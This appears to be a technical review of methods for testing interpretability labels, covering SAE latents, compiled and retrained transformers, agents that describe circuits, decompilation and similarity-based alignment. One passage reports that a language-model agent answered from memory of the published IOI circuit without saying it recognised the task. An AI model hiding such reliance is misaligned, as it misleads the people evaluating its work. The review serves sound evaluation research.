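- **Expr** consists of arithmetic expressions with the operator first. Its hidden variable is the number of expressions still needed to finish the sequence.
- **English** consists of simple sentences built from six parts of speech, with ten words each.

The Expr counter starts at 1. An operator that takes n inputs adds n − 1, and a digit subtracts 1. In the sequence of a two-input operator, 3, a one-input operator and 5, the counter goes from 1 to 2, 1, 1 and then 0, at which point the expression is complete.

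All three networks produced valid sequences more than 99% of the time. Menon and colleagues labeled latents by hand, because a language model might not know these grammars, and measured each label's correlation with its latent's activations. The correlation was 0.999 for adverbs, 0.985 for adjectives and 0.972 for "one more expression needed". The lowest correlation they listed was 0.81, for a property of Dyck-2.

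They then set latents to fixed values while the network generated text. If the "one more expression needed" latent controlled the counter, setting it to its maximum should make the network stop after one more expression. In the examples they report, the network still produced exactly as many more expressions as it needed (4, 1, 2 or 8), whether they set the latent to its maximum, zero or the negative of its maximum. Changing the adjective latent had essentially no effect on the mix of parts of speech or on how many sentences were grammatical.

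The networks must still use something equivalent to these variables, or they couldn't produce valid sequences so reliably. The two tests probably give different results because they examine different parts of the SAE. The correlation shows that the encoder detects the variable, while the intervention changes the activation along the decoder direction, which may have little effect on the next layer. Other latents may also carry the same information. The SAE with the adjective latent kept up to 128 latents active on each word, as many as the activation has dimensions, so changing one of them may do little.

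Finding these latents also depended on small technical choices. Menon and colleagues replaced the networks' activations with SAE reconstructions and counted how often the output was still valid. For TopK SAEs on Expr, the average was 99.9% with no normalisation and 0% when they normalised both the inputs and the reconstructions. For English, the same normalisation lowered the average from 92% to 0.4%. SAEs with a sparsity penalty did much worse in most settings and consistently failed to find interpretable features.

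To get latents that affect the output, Menon and colleagues added a term to the SAE's training loss. Let g(l) be the network's output when its latents have the values l. For two similar tokens in a sequence, with latents l₁ and l₂, and a random λ between 0 and 1, the extra term is

‖g(λl₁ + (1 − λ)l₂) − λg(l₁) − (1 − λ)g(l₂)‖².

The loss term is small when blending two sets of latents blends the outputs in the same proportions. SAEs trained with this term had latents for adjectives, verbs and adverbs that changed the output as expected. For example, increasing the adjective latent made nouns more common, because only a noun can follow an adjective in this grammar. Large changes also made many sentences ungrammatical.

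The new SAEs had no such latents for nouns, pronouns or conjunctions. What can follow a noun depends on whether it is the subject or the object, so the network must use earlier words. Menon and colleagues suggest that their loss favours variables with a nearly linear effect on the output, which excludes those that depend on context. This would also explain why the method found nothing in Dyck-2 or Expr. The added term made some labels more useful for predicting interventions, but it also restricted which variables could get a latent.

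Hindupur and colleagues later used the same English grammar to compare SAE designs. SpaDE had latents that detected parts of speech with a perfect F1 score. Standard and JumpReLU SAEs scored lower, and the sparsity at which they did best differed between parts of speech, so no single setting would have given the best latents for all of them. These scores measure only detection, and Menon and colleagues had shown that a latent with excellent detection scores can have no visible effect.

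### Shapes in synthetic images

Before SAEs became common, researchers tested concept discovery on images with known contents. In *On Completeness-Aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks*, Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2019) generated images from 15 shapes, each present with probability one half. Only five of the shapes determined each image's labels. The colours were random, so a correct concept had to depend on shape alone.

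Their method looks for directions from which one can recover the network's predictions. They call this completeness and define it as

(accuracy using only the concepts − chance) / (the network's accuracy − chance).

Judging concepts together can catch what judging them separately misses. Suppose the right answer is "yes" when an odd number of five shapes are present. Knowing whether each of four shapes is present is no better than guessing, because the fifth can always reverse the answer. Four correct concepts therefore have a completeness of 0, while all five have a completeness of 1.

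Yeh and colleagues then asked 20 people to name the discovered concepts. Each person tested two methods, and eight people judged each method. For each of five concepts, they looked at the ten closest image patches and chose from the list of 15 the shape that the patches had in common. "Correct" below is the average number of the five relevant shapes that people identified, and "agreed" is the average number of concepts for which a person gave the most common answer.

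| Method | Correct (of 5) | Agreed (of 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Yeh and colleagues' method | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| Principal component analysis | 3.9 | 4.4 |
| k-means clustering | 3.8 | 4.8 |
| ACE, using square patches | 3.0 | 4.6 |
| ACE, using image segments | 2.8 | 4.8 |

ACE, an earlier method, clusters pieces of images. Every method beat random guessing, which would identify about 1.5 relevant shapes. People agreed almost as much about the worst method as about the best, which is a problem for the agreement check that Kim and colleagues use.

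The answer key lists only the shapes that affect the labels. This favours the winning method, because completeness rewards finding exactly those shapes. The other methods look for structure in the activations without using the network's predictions. If one of them finds a shape that the layer represents but that doesn't affect the labels, the study counts this as a mistake, even though the method has correctly identified something the layer contains.

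### How correlated concepts get undeserved credit

In *ICON decomposition*, Rane, Simnacher and colleagues (2026) planted irrelevant concepts to see which methods would treat them as relevant. ICON estimates how much of a layer's variance each concept in a given list explains. It doesn't discover or name concepts, but the test shows how a plausible label can be wrong.

The images come from a simulator with 16 adjustable attributes, such as the colour and position of shapes. One attribute represents the true signal, which affects both the image and the answer that the network has to predict. The other attributes depend on some of the 100 concepts in the answer key:

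| Type of concept | Number | Can influence the network's activations? |
|---|---|---|
| Confounders, which affect both the image and the answer | 2 | Yes |
| Concepts that affect only the image | 13 | Yes |
| Concepts that affect only the answer | 3 | No |
| Concepts that merely correlate with one of the first 15 | 60 | No |
| Unrelated concepts | 22 | No |

Rane and colleagues trained 90 networks across six versions of this set-up, with a different balance between the true signal and the confounders in each. They defined the true importance of a variable z in a layer with activations h as

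Var(E[h | do(z)]) / Var(h).

Here do(z) means setting z to a chosen value while the other variables still vary. The numerator measures how much the average activation changes from one value of z to another. The answer key therefore describes each trained network, not only its data. The 13 concepts that affect only the image accounted for 72–84% of the total importance two layers before the output, but only 1–2% at the output, because the networks had discarded most of the information that wasn't needed for the output.

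Suppose a layer's activation is simply concept A, and concept B has a correlation of 0.6 with A but no effect on the network. Common measures divide the credit as follows:

| Method | Credit for A | Credit for B |
|---|---|---|
| Testing each concept separately | 1.00 | 0.36 |
| Partial R² (what is lost when one concept is left out) | 0.64 | 0 |
| Shapley R² (the average gain over every order of adding concepts) | 0.82 | 0.18 |
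| ICON | 1.00 | 0 |

When tested separately, B gets a credit of 0.6² = 0.36 because knowing A helps to predict B. Partial R² avoids this but gives A too little credit, because B can partly replace it. ICON finds combinations of concepts that vary together with the activations. Within each combination, it starts with the concept that contributes most and gives the others credit only for what they add. This rule could also give too little credit to a weaker concept that the network uses. If A is missing from the list, all four methods give B a credit of 0.36.

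Rane and colleagues compared ICON with seven other methods, including linear probes and two methods based on concept directions. They converted each method's scores into shares that add up to 1. A method's error is half the sum of the absolute differences between its shares and the true shares, so it ranges from 0 for a perfect match to 1 for complete disagreement.

| Layer | ICON's error | Lowest error among the other methods |
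|---|---|---|
| Two before the output | 0.34 | 0.52 (marginal R², which tests concepts separately) |
| One before the output | 0.22 | 0.39 (partial R²) |
| Output | 0.15 | 0.14 (partial R²) |

These results come from tests with 30 concepts and 500 images. With all 100 concepts, ICON's error in the layer before the output stayed at about 0.20, while the errors of the other seven methods ranged from 0.40 to 0.85. As the correlation rose from 0 to 0.6, the credit that linear probes assigned to irrelevant concepts grew to 8 to 12 times its initial level, while the credit that ICON assigned to them rose by at most 20%.

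ICON leads partly because the true importances are shares of variance, which ICON estimates, whereas probe scores measure how easily a concept can be predicted. ICON also leads partly because it needs less data, since partial R² nearly matched it in the layer before the output when partial R² had 5,000 images.

Rane and colleagues repeated the test on a skin-cancer classifier by adding an artificial microscope border to some of the images. One classifier was trained on images without the border, so its last two layers should not depend on it. In the test images, the border's correlation with melanoma ranged from 0.30 to 0.94. ICON always assigned the border less than 1% of the credit in those layers. The linear probe assigned it up to 12%, and this share rose with the correlation in the test images even though the classifier stayed the same.

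## Compiling known programs into transformers

When a program is compiled into a network, experimenters know in advance where each variable is stored and whether the output depends on it. They had to check both in the networks trained on games. The labels in these tests describe whole network components, which are larger units than SAE latents.

### From a program to weights

A transformer keeps a vector for each token in its input, and its components read these vectors and add to them in sequence. An MLP (multilayer perceptron) works on each token's vector separately. An attention head moves information between tokens. For each token, it assigns weights that sum to 1 across that token and the earlier ones, then adds the weighted average of what it reads from them to the token's vector.

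RASP, a small programming language that Weiss and colleagues introduced in 2021, has operations that correspond to these components. Each variable is a sequence with one value per position. For the input "hello", the built-in variable `tokens` is h, e, l, l, o and `indices` is 0, 1, 2, 3, 4. An elementwise operation, such as multiplying every index by 3, changes each value separately, as an MLP does. Two other operations together correspond to an attention head. `select` chooses which positions each position reads from, and `aggregate` averages the values there.

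The standard example is a program called frac_prevs, which computes the running fraction of tokens equal to "x":

```
is_x       = (tokens == "x")
prevs      = select(indices, indices, <=)
frac_prevs = aggregate(prevs, is_x)
```

For the input "x a c x", the variables are:

| | Position 1 | Position 2 | Position 3 | Position 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token | x | a | c | x |
| is_x | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
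| Positions selected | 1 | 1–2 | 1–3 | 1–4 |
| frac_prevs | 1 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

Lindner, Kramár and colleagues (2023), in *Tracr*, describe a compiler that turns such programs into transformers. It works in six steps:

1. Draw the program as a graph, with one node per operation.
2. Work out which values each variable can take. The list is finite because the vocabulary and the input length are limited.
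3. Translate each node separately, using MLPs for elementwise operations and attention heads for select-aggregate pairs.
4. Assign these pieces to layers so that each one comes after those it depends on.
5. Give every variable its own dimensions in the token vectors, perpendicular to those of all other variables.
6. Write out the weight matrices.

The compiled frac_prevs network has token vectors of 14 numbers. Twelve encode the input, one holds is_x and one holds frac_prevs. An MLP writes a 1 into the is_x dimension wherever the token is "x". An attention head in the next layer gives equal weight to all positions so far, so its average of is_x is the running fraction of "x" tokens. The network also has an attention layer before these two components and an MLP after them, which do nothing and are there only because the architecture alternates attention and MLP layers, starting with attention.

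### Why compiled weights are too easy

Step 5 makes Tracr networks a poor test of the extraction step. Each planted variable already has its own dimensions, so there is no superposition to undo, and a tool could find is_x by looking at the 14 numbers one at a time. Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024), in *INTERPBENCH*, add that most of the weights and activations in these networks are zero, unlike those of a trained network. A method tuned to work on Tracr networks may therefore rely on properties that trained networks don't have.

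Lindner and colleagues tried to make their networks more realistic by compressing the token vectors into fewer dimensions. They trained a single matrix to do this and kept all other weights fixed. The compressed networks dropped unnecessary variables and stored less important ones in superposition, as Elhage and colleagues had found in much simpler networks. However, Gupta and colleagues point out that compression doesn't change the network's structure, so components that were entirely zero are still there and easy to rule out.

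### Retraining with swapped activations

Gupta and colleagues instead trained new networks to work the same way as the compiled ones. Their collection, InterpBench, has 86 small transformers, 85 of which implement RASP programs. GPT-4 wrote 26 of these programs. The other 59 come from TracrBench, a set that Thurnherr and Scheurer generated with language models in 2024. Each new network has up to four attention heads per layer, usually more than the program needs, so some heads have no role. Gupta's team assigns each of the program's attention steps to a randomly chosen head in the corresponding layer, and its elementwise steps to that layer's MLP. The components with a role form the network's circuit.

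Training on correct answers alone would not make the network use the assigned components. The method therefore swaps activations between two inputs, which researchers call an interchange intervention. Suppose the base input is "x a c x" and the source input is "c a a x":

| | Position 1 | Position 2 | Position 3 | Position 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| is_x for the base input | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Normal output for the base input | 1 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
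| is_x for the source input | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Output for the base input after the swap | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1/4 |

The last row comes from running the program on the base input with is_x copied from the source input. The experimenters do the same to the network by copying the output of the MLP assigned to is_x from the source run into the base run. If the network's output differs from the last row, training adjusts the weights to reduce the difference. To match the program, the MLP has to carry is_x, and the rest of the network has to use it as the program does.

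This earlier method, interchange intervention training, never swaps the activations of components without a role, so they can still affect the output. Gupta and colleagues illustrate the problem with a program that computes 3x + 2. Suppose the network adds the outputs of three components, which compute 3x, x and 2 − x, and only the first has a role. The total is correct, and swapping the first component's activation between inputs has the right effect, because the other two always add up to 2. But swapping only the second component's activation changes the output, even though that component has no role.

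Their strict version adds a second kind of swap. It takes a component that has no role, copies its activation from the source run into the base run, and penalises any change from the correct output for the base input. A third loss penalises wrong answers when nothing is swapped.

Training continues until two accuracies reach 100% on separate validation data:

- **Interchange intervention accuracy** is the share of swaps of circuit components after which the network gives the same output as the program.
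- **Strict interchange intervention accuracy** is the share of swaps of other components after which the output stays the same.

Gupta and colleagues report both figures for their 16 main networks, and they trained the other RASP networks later with a slightly different version of the method. When they repeated the swaps on test data, components outside the circuit had no measurable effect in 12 of the 16 networks. The largest effect was in frac_prevs, where swapping one such component changed the output on 9% of inputs. (For numerical outputs, they counted any difference of 0.05 or more as a change.)

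For inputs like those in training, this is good evidence that each circuit component carries its variable and that swapping any other component makes almost no difference. It doesn't show that the other components are unnecessary. A component that always adds the same vector passes the strict test because swapping it changes nothing, but setting it to zero removes that vector. In one network, zeroing a typical component outside the circuit changed the output on 75% of inputs. An agent that tested such a component by zeroing it would wrongly conclude that it had a role.

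The answer key also identifies only whole components. For example, it gives the MLP that carries is_x but not the direction in that MLP's output that represents it. Gupta and colleagues did not test SAEs on these networks because each network performs only one task and has too few variables for the results to mean much. InterpBench is therefore mainly useful for testing the naming step.

The retrained networks' weights are distributed similarly to those of networks trained only on correct answers. The retrained networks also respond more like those networks when ACDC, a method for finding circuits, removes the parts it classifies as unimportant. But their gradients (how much the loss changes when the weights or activations change slightly) are unusually small, possibly because of training to 100%.

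Earlier comparisons on a few tasks, some of them with Tracr networks, had found little difference between ACDC and another method, subnetwork probing. On InterpBench, ACDC was clearly better at finding the planted circuits (p ≈ 0.0004). This may be partly because subnetwork probing relies on gradients.

### Famous circuits and memorised answers

An alternative to planting a circuit is to use a natural one that people have already explained. The best-known example performs indirect object identification (IOI), the task of completing "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". In 2022, Wang and colleagues identified the attention heads in GPT-2 small that do this and what each one contributes.

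A published circuit may be incomplete. In *Sparse Autoencoders Enable Scalable and Reliable Circuit Identification in Language Models*, O'Neill and Bui (2024) used an SAE to identify the heads involved in this task. They trained it on head outputs from only ten examples, half of them altered so that no name was the right answer, and looked for heads whose latents responded only to the unaltered examples. The method selected 40 heads, while the published circuit has 26. At least 14 of those 40 heads are either mistakes or heads the human researchers missed, and comparing them with the published circuit can't show which. Gupta and colleagues found that some GPT-2 heads outside the published circuit affect the output more than some heads inside it.

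The labels can be doubtful too. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) checked a head in another language model, Pythia-160M, that earlier researchers had called a "previous-token head". On 150 ordinary texts, it attended most strongly to the previous token only 42% of the time. An agent that labelled this head differently would lose marks for disagreeing with the published label, even if the agent's label was better.

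A language model's training data may also have contained the answers. Haklay and colleagues built an agent from Claude Opus 4.1 and compared its labels with human explanations of six circuits. When they asked the same model about the IOI circuit without letting it run experiments, it listed heads by layer and number and described what each group does. GPT-5, which judged the labels, also recalled the circuit.

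This was hard to notice from the agent's work. It never said it recognised the task, it mostly avoided the original paper's terms, and its labels were imperfect even though it knew the published answer. Given only the task for another circuit, which it didn't claim to know, the model guessed an algorithm close to the published one.

To find out how much the agent relied on memory, Haklay and colleagues corrupted its evidence. They replaced each experimental result with

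(1 − α) × the real result + α × a shuffled version,

and raised α from 0 to 1. Labels for the IOI circuit got much worse once α exceeded 0.7, so the agent wasn't relying on memory alone. Below that level they hardly changed. Memory may have filled the gaps, or the agent may have been able to see the pattern through the noise.

New planted circuits avoid the problem of recall. No paper in a model's training data could say that head 2 in the second layer of a particular small network computes frac_prevs, because the experimenters had only just assigned it that role at random. Gupta and colleagues have published their networks together with the answers, however, so models trained later could recall them. Even when a circuit is new, a model that knows what the network does can often guess what its parts are likely to do.

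### Testing an agent's descriptions

Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, turned InterpBench into a test of labels. Their benchmark, AgenticInterpBench, leaves out IOI because of the risk of memorisation and has 84 circuits with 163 components. Most circuits are small, with an average of about two components and a maximum of ten. Khan and colleagues traced each component back to the program variable it implements, wrote a short description of its role, and gave it one of five tags:

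| Tag | What the component does | Type | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mapper | Transforms the value at each position | MLP | 72 |
| Combiner | Merges two or more earlier results | MLP | 33 |
| Aggregator | Summarises several positions, such as by counting | Attention head | 32 |
| Indicator | Detects a yes-or-no property of a token | MLP | 15 |
| Router | Moves a value from one position to another | Attention head | 11 |

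In frac_prevs, the MLP is an indicator and the attention head is an aggregator.

Their agent, HyVE, receives the network, a list of the components in its circuit and five examples of inputs and outputs. It examines one component at a time. It writes and runs code to observe the component's activations, proposes a role, and then designs an intervention to test the proposal. If the test fails, it tries again, up to three times in total. It sees the list of tags only after it has studied every component, so the tags can't influence its hypotheses. Finally, it assigns the tags and describes each component's role and the task of the whole network.

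For the MLP in frac_prevs, a version of HyVE based on Claude Sonnet 4.6 compared the outputs for different tokens. The output for "x" was about 2.65 away from those for other tokens, while the outputs for any two other tokens were at most 0.07 apart. HyVE proposed that the MLP detects "x" and tested this by swapping the MLP's output between "x" and another token. The swap produced 97% of the expected effect in one direction and 99% in the other. HyVE then chose the correct tag and wrote an accurate description.

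The description of the attention head was right that the head computes the running fraction of "x" tokens, but wrong that it attends mainly to positions with an "x". If the head gave an "x" twice as much weight as an "a", its average of is_x over "x a" would be 2/3 instead of 1/2. The agent had planned to test its hypothesis by replacing the head's output with its average and measuring the damage. This test can show that the head is necessary but not how it distributes its attention, so it couldn't have exposed the mistake.

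Khan and colleagues tested HyVE with four language models, all older than today's strongest. Two language-model judges scored each component description as wrong (0), partly right (0.5) or right (1), and each task description as wrong or right. The lower of the two judges' scores counted. On a sample of ten tasks, the judges agreed well with people, with a kappa of 0.76 for component descriptions and 0.80 for task descriptions.

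| Model | Correct tags | Component descriptions | Task descriptions | Code that ran without errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.79 | 0.58 | 0.75 | 0.93 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.76 | 0.59 | 0.83 | 0.80 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.74 | 0.46 | 0.63 | 0.52 |
| Qwen-3-Coder-30B | 0.67 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.62 |

The tag scores are less impressive than they look because simple rules also score well. Always answering "mapper" would be right for 72 of the 163 components, or 44%. The agent also knows whether each component is an MLP or an attention head. Answering "mapper" for every MLP and "aggregator" for every attention head would be right for 104 components, or 64%, without looking at any activations. Qwen scored barely above 64%, and Claude scored about two fifths of the way from 64% to 100%.

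The component descriptions are a harder test because they have to name the specific variable. The best model got less than 60% of the available credit for them. A model can also choose the right tag for a component without describing it well. Qwen chose the right tag for two thirds of the components but got only a quarter of the credit for describing them.

### Where the agent went wrong

Khan and colleagues examined each stage of the process on 17 components. The three commercial models' hypotheses nearly always followed from the observations, with an average score of 1.94 out of 2. Qwen averaged 1.41, often losing points for adding details it had not observed. A hypothesis can score high and still be wrong, because several roles can fit the same observation.

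The tests were weaker than the hypotheses. People rated how well each planned intervention would test the claim, and the averages were 1.71 out of 2 for GPT-5.4, 1.41 for Gemini, 1.24 for Claude and 0.71 for Qwen. The raters often disagreed on this question (kappa was 0.37), so the smaller differences may not mean much. GPT-5.4 designed the best tests, but only about half of its code ran. The common errors were ordinary programming mistakes, such as arrays of the wrong shape or positions off by one because of the marker at the start of each sequence. As a result, GPT-5.4 left more components without a confirmed hypothesis than the other two commercial models.

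Removing the testing stage lowered Claude's score for component descriptions from 0.58 to 0.51, Gemini's from 0.59 to 0.53 and GPT-5.4's from 0.46 to 0.45, so most of each score came from the first guess. Khan and colleagues argue that even a correct first guess needs to pass a test before anyone accepts it as an explanation of the mechanism. A user without an answer key has no other way to tell good guesses from bad ones.

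### How much the examples give away

The task descriptions are weak evidence that HyVE interpreted the circuit correctly, because the five examples may be enough to work out the task. One network in the benchmark turns 2, 4, 6 into 6, 12, 18. The rule could be "multiply by 3" or "multiply by the length of the sequence", and an example of a different length would distinguish the two. HyVE's instructions also require it to check its description against at least two examples and to favor the examples if they conflict with what it found inside the network.

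Khan and colleagues did not measure how well the models do with the examples alone, but their comparison with Claude Code, a general-purpose coding agent, comes close. They gave it 31 of the circuits, with the same Claude model and information as HyVE but no prescribed procedure. It described the task correctly as often as HyVE did (0.767 for both), but its tags and component descriptions were worse. Claude Code intervened on the network in only 15 cases. In 12 it only observed activations, and in the other four it worked from the examples without loading the network. The examples probably account for much of the task score, and only the tags and component descriptions can show what an agent learned from inside the network.

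Those can also be partly guessed. If a network computes the running fraction of "x" with one MLP followed by one attention head, there are few sensible ways to divide the computation between them.

One way to rule out such guesses is to test the agent on networks that do the same task by different methods. For *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) wrote six RASP programs that check whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four sort the list and compare it with the correct order, while two look for duplicates by counting. They then used Gupta and colleagues' method to make 100 networks from each program, all at least 96% accurate.

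The activations differed even though the answers were nearly the same. Sun and Toneva scored, from 0 to 1, whether networks made from two different programs were as similar to each other as networks made from the same program. The average score was 0.43 among the four sorting programs but 0.01 between sorting and counting programs. An agent that gave the same explanation for a sorting network and a counting network would clearly be basing it on the task. Nobody seems to have run this test on a labelling agent.

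*FIND* (Schwettmann, Rott Shaham and colleagues, 2023), an earlier benchmark, directly measured how well language models can describe a function from its inputs and outputs. It contains more than 2,000 functions. Some transform numbers or strings, and others imitate parts of a language model. For example, one function returns a high value for words associated with plants, and another returns the capital of a country unless the country is in Asia. The model being tested chooses inputs, receives the outputs and has to write a description, a piece of code or both.

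Schwettmann and colleagues scored code by running it. For numerical functions, the squared error had to be below 10% of the function's average squared value, and for strings, the output had to match on ten test inputs. To score a description, they showed a language model three input-output pairs and asked which pair fitted the description. This avoids deciding whether two phrases mean the same thing, but guessing is right a third of the time. It also gives a lot of credit to a description that leaves out an exception. If a function gives the capital of a country except for countries in Asia, the description "gives the capital of a country" fails only when the test uses an Asian country.

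The best agent in 2023 failed to describe 48% of the functions adequately. It often got the general behaviour right but missed local details, such as a range of inputs where the function behaves differently. FIND's functions have no internal parts to examine, so the benchmark tests only prediction, the first of the three claims in a label. AgenticInterpBench also tests the other two.

### A circuit in Llama-3-8B

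Khan and colleagues also tested HyVE on Llama-3-8B, a language model that nobody had built to follow a program. It can answer prompts such as "12+30+5=", and in 2025 Mamidanna and colleagues identified a circuit for this. Khan and colleagues chose ten components, ran their own interventions on 99 prompts and wrote a reference description of each component. They did this carefully, but the descriptions are still human interpretations and can't be checked against a known program. Mamidanna and colleagues published their study after the reported training cut-offs of the three models tested, which reduces the risk of memorisation.

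Three people rated the descriptions:

| Model | Right | Partly right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 8 | 2 | 0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 6 | 3 | 1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1 | 2 | 7 |

Gemini's descriptions were narrowly the best on the planted circuits but by far the worst here. Ten components from one circuit are too few to establish a new ranking, but they show that the old one may not carry over.

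Gemini typically erred by treating a component as important because its output pointed towards the right answer. A late MLP in this circuit shows why that fails. Reading its output directly as a prediction puts the correct answer among the top five tokens on 57% of prompts, but deleting the MLP lowers the model's accuracy only from 100% to 99%. A correct label should describe the MLP as carrying information about the answer that the model's accuracy hardly depends on.

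The circuit also has backups, which working on small compiled networks doesn't prepare an agent for. Three attention heads bring the third number to the end of the prompt, where the model writes its answer. Deleting the main head lowers accuracy from 100% to 75%. Deleting the second alone lowers it only to 98%, but deleting both lowers it to 41%, and deleting all three lowers it to 12%. HyVE, using Claude, first proposed that the third head was a main route for this number. Deleting that head had no effect, so the agent rejected the hypothesis, proposed that the head was a backup, and confirmed this by deleting all three.

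### From weights back to programs

A program is a stricter label than a sentence because anyone can run it and compare the results. Thurnherr and Riesen (2024), in *Neural Decompiling of Tracr Transformers*, tried to recover whole programs from the weights of transformers compiled by Tracr. They generated about 533,000 random RASP programs of 5 to 12 lines, compiled them, and trained a transformer to translate the weights back into code. On 1,000 new programs, it reproduced 26% exactly, and 73% of its outputs behaved the same way as the original program.

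The difference between the two figures is the share of programs that give the right outputs but compute them differently from the original. Some differ only trivially, such as "n if positive, otherwise 0" in place of "the absolute value of n", which are the same when n is a count. But matching outputs is weak evidence that the mechanism has been recovered, as the sorting and counting networks show. Thurnherr and Riesen also warn that their decompiler may not work on trained networks, because trained weights are dense while Tracr's are sparse and regular. The decompiler was about a thousand times larger than the networks it decompiled.

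Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, decompiled small transformers trained in the ordinary way, without using a model that has learned to translate weights. Their method first rewrites the network as a very long program in a variant of RASP, with a separate line for each path that information can take. This program is exactly equivalent to the network if the network's normalisation steps can be replaced with a fixed linear operation. The method then removes every line that makes little difference to the output and, where it can, replaces learned matrices with simple rules such as "attend to the same token". They counted the result as a success if the short program matched the network's predictions on at least 90% of inputs.

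For the task of finding the most frequent character in a string, the program for a one-layer network initially had 56 lines, and the program for a four-layer network had 16,201,616. The reduction shortened both to the same kind of three-line program, which calculates how common each character is and picks the most common one.

Another network had learned to copy a string in which no character repeats. Its program first records the previous character at each position. It then finds the position whose recorded character matches the current one and outputs the character at that position. For example, if the string is "a c b" and the network has just written "c", it finds the position after "c" and writes "b". Researchers had already proposed this mechanism for copying, and the method recovered it without being given a description of it.

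Success depended on whether a network had learned a general solution. Huang, Bakalova and colleagues trained on inputs of fewer than 50 tokens and then tested on inputs of 51 to 150:

| | Worked on longer inputs | Of these, decompiled | Failed on longer inputs | Of these, decompiled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic tasks | 8 | 8 | 3 | 0 |
| Formal languages | 14 | 9 | 3 | 0 |

They suggest that the networks that failed on longer inputs had learned a tangled set of special cases that no short program can express. The table fits this explanation, although the method could also cause a failure. For example, one network that had learned to match brackets couldn't be decompiled because its normalisation steps weren't close enough to linear.

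These networks had no planted program, so nobody can check the recovered programs against a known correct one. The evidence is still stronger than a match in behaviour, because each program comes from the network's own weights and deleting parts of the network guided the pruning. A person has to interpret some of the lines. In the program for sorting numbers, one step remained a learned function that matched none of the simple rules. It was in effect an unlabeled component, and Huang, Bakalova and colleagues worked out what it did from its outputs for sample inputs.

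## Naming features by matching similarity structure alone

One can also name features using only their similarities to one another, without descriptions or examples of features paired with concepts. Suppose a network has one feature for each of several colours, and people have rated how different those colours look. If the distances among the features follow the same pattern as the ratings, one can align the two patterns and give each feature the name of the colour it matches.

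The usual method is Gromov-Wasserstein alignment. It starts from two tables, where Dᵢⱼ is the distance between features i and j, and D′ₖₗ is the distance between concepts k and l. It then looks for the plan Γ that minimises

Σ (Dᵢⱼ − D′ₖₗ)² Γᵢₖ Γⱼₗ, summed over all i, j, k and l.

Γᵢₖ is the weight that matches feature i to concept k. With n features and n concepts, each row and each column of Γ adds up to 1/n. If all of each feature's weight is on one concept, the sum compares the distance between each pair of features with the distance between their matched concepts. The sum never compares a feature with a concept directly, so the features can be vectors of 768 numbers while the concept distances come from a questionnaire.

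### When the wrong names fit perfectly

Suppose people rate red and orange as 1 apart, orange and yellow as 1 apart, and red and yellow as 2 apart, and the network's three features have the same distances. For each of the six ways to name the features, the table gives the mismatch between the two sets of distances, summed over the three pairs. The last column repeats the calculation with orange and yellow 1.5 apart in both the ratings and the network.

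| Names given to the red, orange and yellow features | Cost if orange–yellow is 1 | Cost if orange–yellow is 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| red, orange, yellow | 0 | 0 |
| yellow, orange, red | 0 | 0.5 |
| orange, red, yellow | 2 | 0.5 |
| red, yellow, orange | 2 | 2 |
| orange, yellow, red | 2 | 1.5 |
| yellow, red, orange | 2 | 1.5 |

With equal gaps, swapping red and yellow doesn't worsen the fit, so the wrong names fit perfectly and no solver can distinguish them from the right ones. The unequal gap makes the right names fit better by 0.5.

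That margin can easily disappear. If the network's own distances are 1.3 for red–orange and 1.2 for orange–yellow, the right names give a mismatch of 0.18 and the swapped names only 0.08. Matching by similarity alone names red and yellow correctly only if the network's distances, like people's judgments, place orange closer to red than to yellow. Knowing the true name of either the red or the yellow feature would also show which is which.

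*Identifiable alignment of unpaired representations* (Syrota, Lopez I Serrano and colleagues, 2026) proves more generally that, for two networks that represent the same kind of data, the true alignment is the only one that fits if and only if the data have no symmetry. A symmetry here is a rearrangement of the data that preserves both the distances and how common each kind of data point is. The paper also proves that exact symmetries are exceptional, because an arbitrarily small change to the distribution can remove them.

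They tested this on two models related by a known rotation. One model represented points on a sphere as they were, and the other rotated them by a fixed amount that the method had to find. When the points covered the sphere evenly, every rotation fitted equally well. When the points gathered around one centre, any rotation about that centre fitted equally well. In both cases the error stayed large however many points the method used. When the points gathered around three centres of unequal weight, only the true rotation fitted, and a simplified method related to Gromov-Wasserstein alignment recovered it to within 5 degrees.

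Near-symmetries in the data can also cause wrong matches. Syrota and colleagues aligned pairs of networks trained on photographs of faces, which look almost as natural when flipped left to right. Their method, which combines Gromov-Wasserstein alignment with the simplified version, succeeded in 28 of 35 attempts. In the other seven, it matched most faces to their mirror images.

One can look for such symmetries without an answer key. In *Securing diagonal integration of multimodal single-cell data against ambiguous mapping*, Zhou, Cao and Lu (2025) study how to match two kinds of measurement made on different cells. They simulated 300 cells with known partners and added noise. In three of their four datasets, the cells lay along two, three or four branches of similar shape, and all the mainstream methods they tested could match a branch to the wrong partner.

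Their remedy is to align one dataset with noisy copies of itself. If these alignments repeatedly swap points that are far apart, the dataset has regions that look alike, and any alignment involving those regions is doubtful. For the colours with equal gaps, this check would flag red and yellow before anyone named a feature.

### Local minima and repeated starts

Even when the right names give the best match, a solver may not find them. Trying every assignment is impractical except for very small vocabularies, so solvers usually start with a guess and improve it step by step.

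Solvers can get stuck at a local minimum, where every small change makes the fit worse. Suppose red, orange, yellow and green lie on a line with gaps of 1, 1 and 1.2. Reversing all four names gives an error of only 0.16. The correct names give an error of 0, but reaching them from the reversed order takes two swaps, red with green and orange with yellow, and any single swap raises the error to at least 4. A solver that makes one swap at a time and accepts only improvements will therefore keep the reversed names.

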